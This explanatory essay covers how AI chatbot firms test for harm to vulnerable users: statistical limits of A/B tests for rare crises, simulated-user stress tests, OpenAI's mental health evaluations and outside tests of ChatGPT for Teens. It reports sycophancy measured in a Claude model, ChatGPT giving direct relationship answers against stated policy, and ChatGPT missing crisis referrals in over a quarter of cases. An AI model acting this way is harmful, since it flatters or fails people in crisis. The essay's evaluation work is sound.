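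Rare crises need a different approach, because even a very large A/B test might miss an increase in them. OpenAI has estimated that about 150 in every 100,000 weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If an update raised this to 153, a test would need about 26 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, about 790 more people in the group with the update would have shown those signs.

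Simulated conversations can find the same problem before anyone gets hurt. If the update harms three of those 150 people, it fails 2% of the users who are at risk. The chance of n test conversations all going well despite a failure rate of p is:

(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate p of 2% and n = 150 conversations, the chance that none fails is about 5%. So if 150 realistic conversations all went well, the firm could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 2%. If the old version failed 5% of the time and the new one failed 7%, detecting the difference would take about 2,200 conversations with each, which is still easy for a firm to run. Making the simulated users behave like people in a crisis is harder, and clinicians are most useful there.

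Experts can be wrong or overcautious, and the clinicians who compared OpenAI's models often disagreed with each other. A firm should therefore decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results, and the person who can stop a launch shouldn't also be responsible for growth. A tester's vague unease is a good reason to delay a launch while the firm investigates, but not to block it forever.

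This kind of unease has already led to useful research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when outside testers finished trying ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024, they told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment, and the feature prompted it to run its first study, with MIT, of how ChatGPT affected their emotional wellbeing. Customers were already using the feature when the results came out in March 2025.

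### What firms say they aim for

In August 2025, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But the company also tracks daily, weekly and monthly return rates, which can rise without users being any better off.

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would help people think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" without giving them an answer. The leaked internal review of ChatGPT's relationship advice suggests that the chatbot hasn't always done so. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It could easily test the reminders by showing them to a random half of users and asking both halves about their sleep and social lives.

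In its account of how Claude should behave, Anthropic says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. The company has measured sycophancy in a new model and surveyed users about their wellbeing. But the survey followed people who already used Claude and didn't compare models, so it couldn't show whether a particular launch was good for them.

Companion firms have published much less about their aims. The public benefit corporation behind Flourish has a legal duty to consider more than profit, but that duty doesn't show what the company measures. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry may reveal more about Character.AI's aims, but it doesn't cover Replika.

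### What OpenAI tests before a launch

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had consulted more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI explains that a language model grades the replies, and that the main score is the share that don't break the company's policies. Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* reports that the score on difficult cases of emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI confirmed that it used the new tests to review GPT-5.1 before release.

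The tests have since become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. This should help reveal problems that build up over a long conversation. But these tests measure what the chatbot writes, not its effect on the reader, so a chatbot could pass all of them and still replace someone's daily phone call to their mother.

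The Astra card also lists outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but none under the heading of health. OpenAI could invite outside groups to test the model on mental health too.

Outsiders can already test the finished product. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and it fell below the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines. Repeating the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts was a sensible way to see what had changed, although OpenAI could have altered the underlying model in the same weeks. The institute also has a conflict of interest, because it takes money from the technology industry, including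 some of the companies whose products it tests.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. OpenAI may be right about the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. The testers received none when they discussed suicide or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts, but they received some for accounts with weeks of such conversations. New test accounts may therefore make the system look worse than it is for a teenager who uses ChatGPT every day. But parents would reasonably expect an alert the first time their child mentions suicide.

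Anyone with a few dozen accounts can repeat a test like this. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was getting better at measuring whether ChatGPT is useful to people over the long term, but this claim is much harder to check because the company didn't name the measure or give any results.
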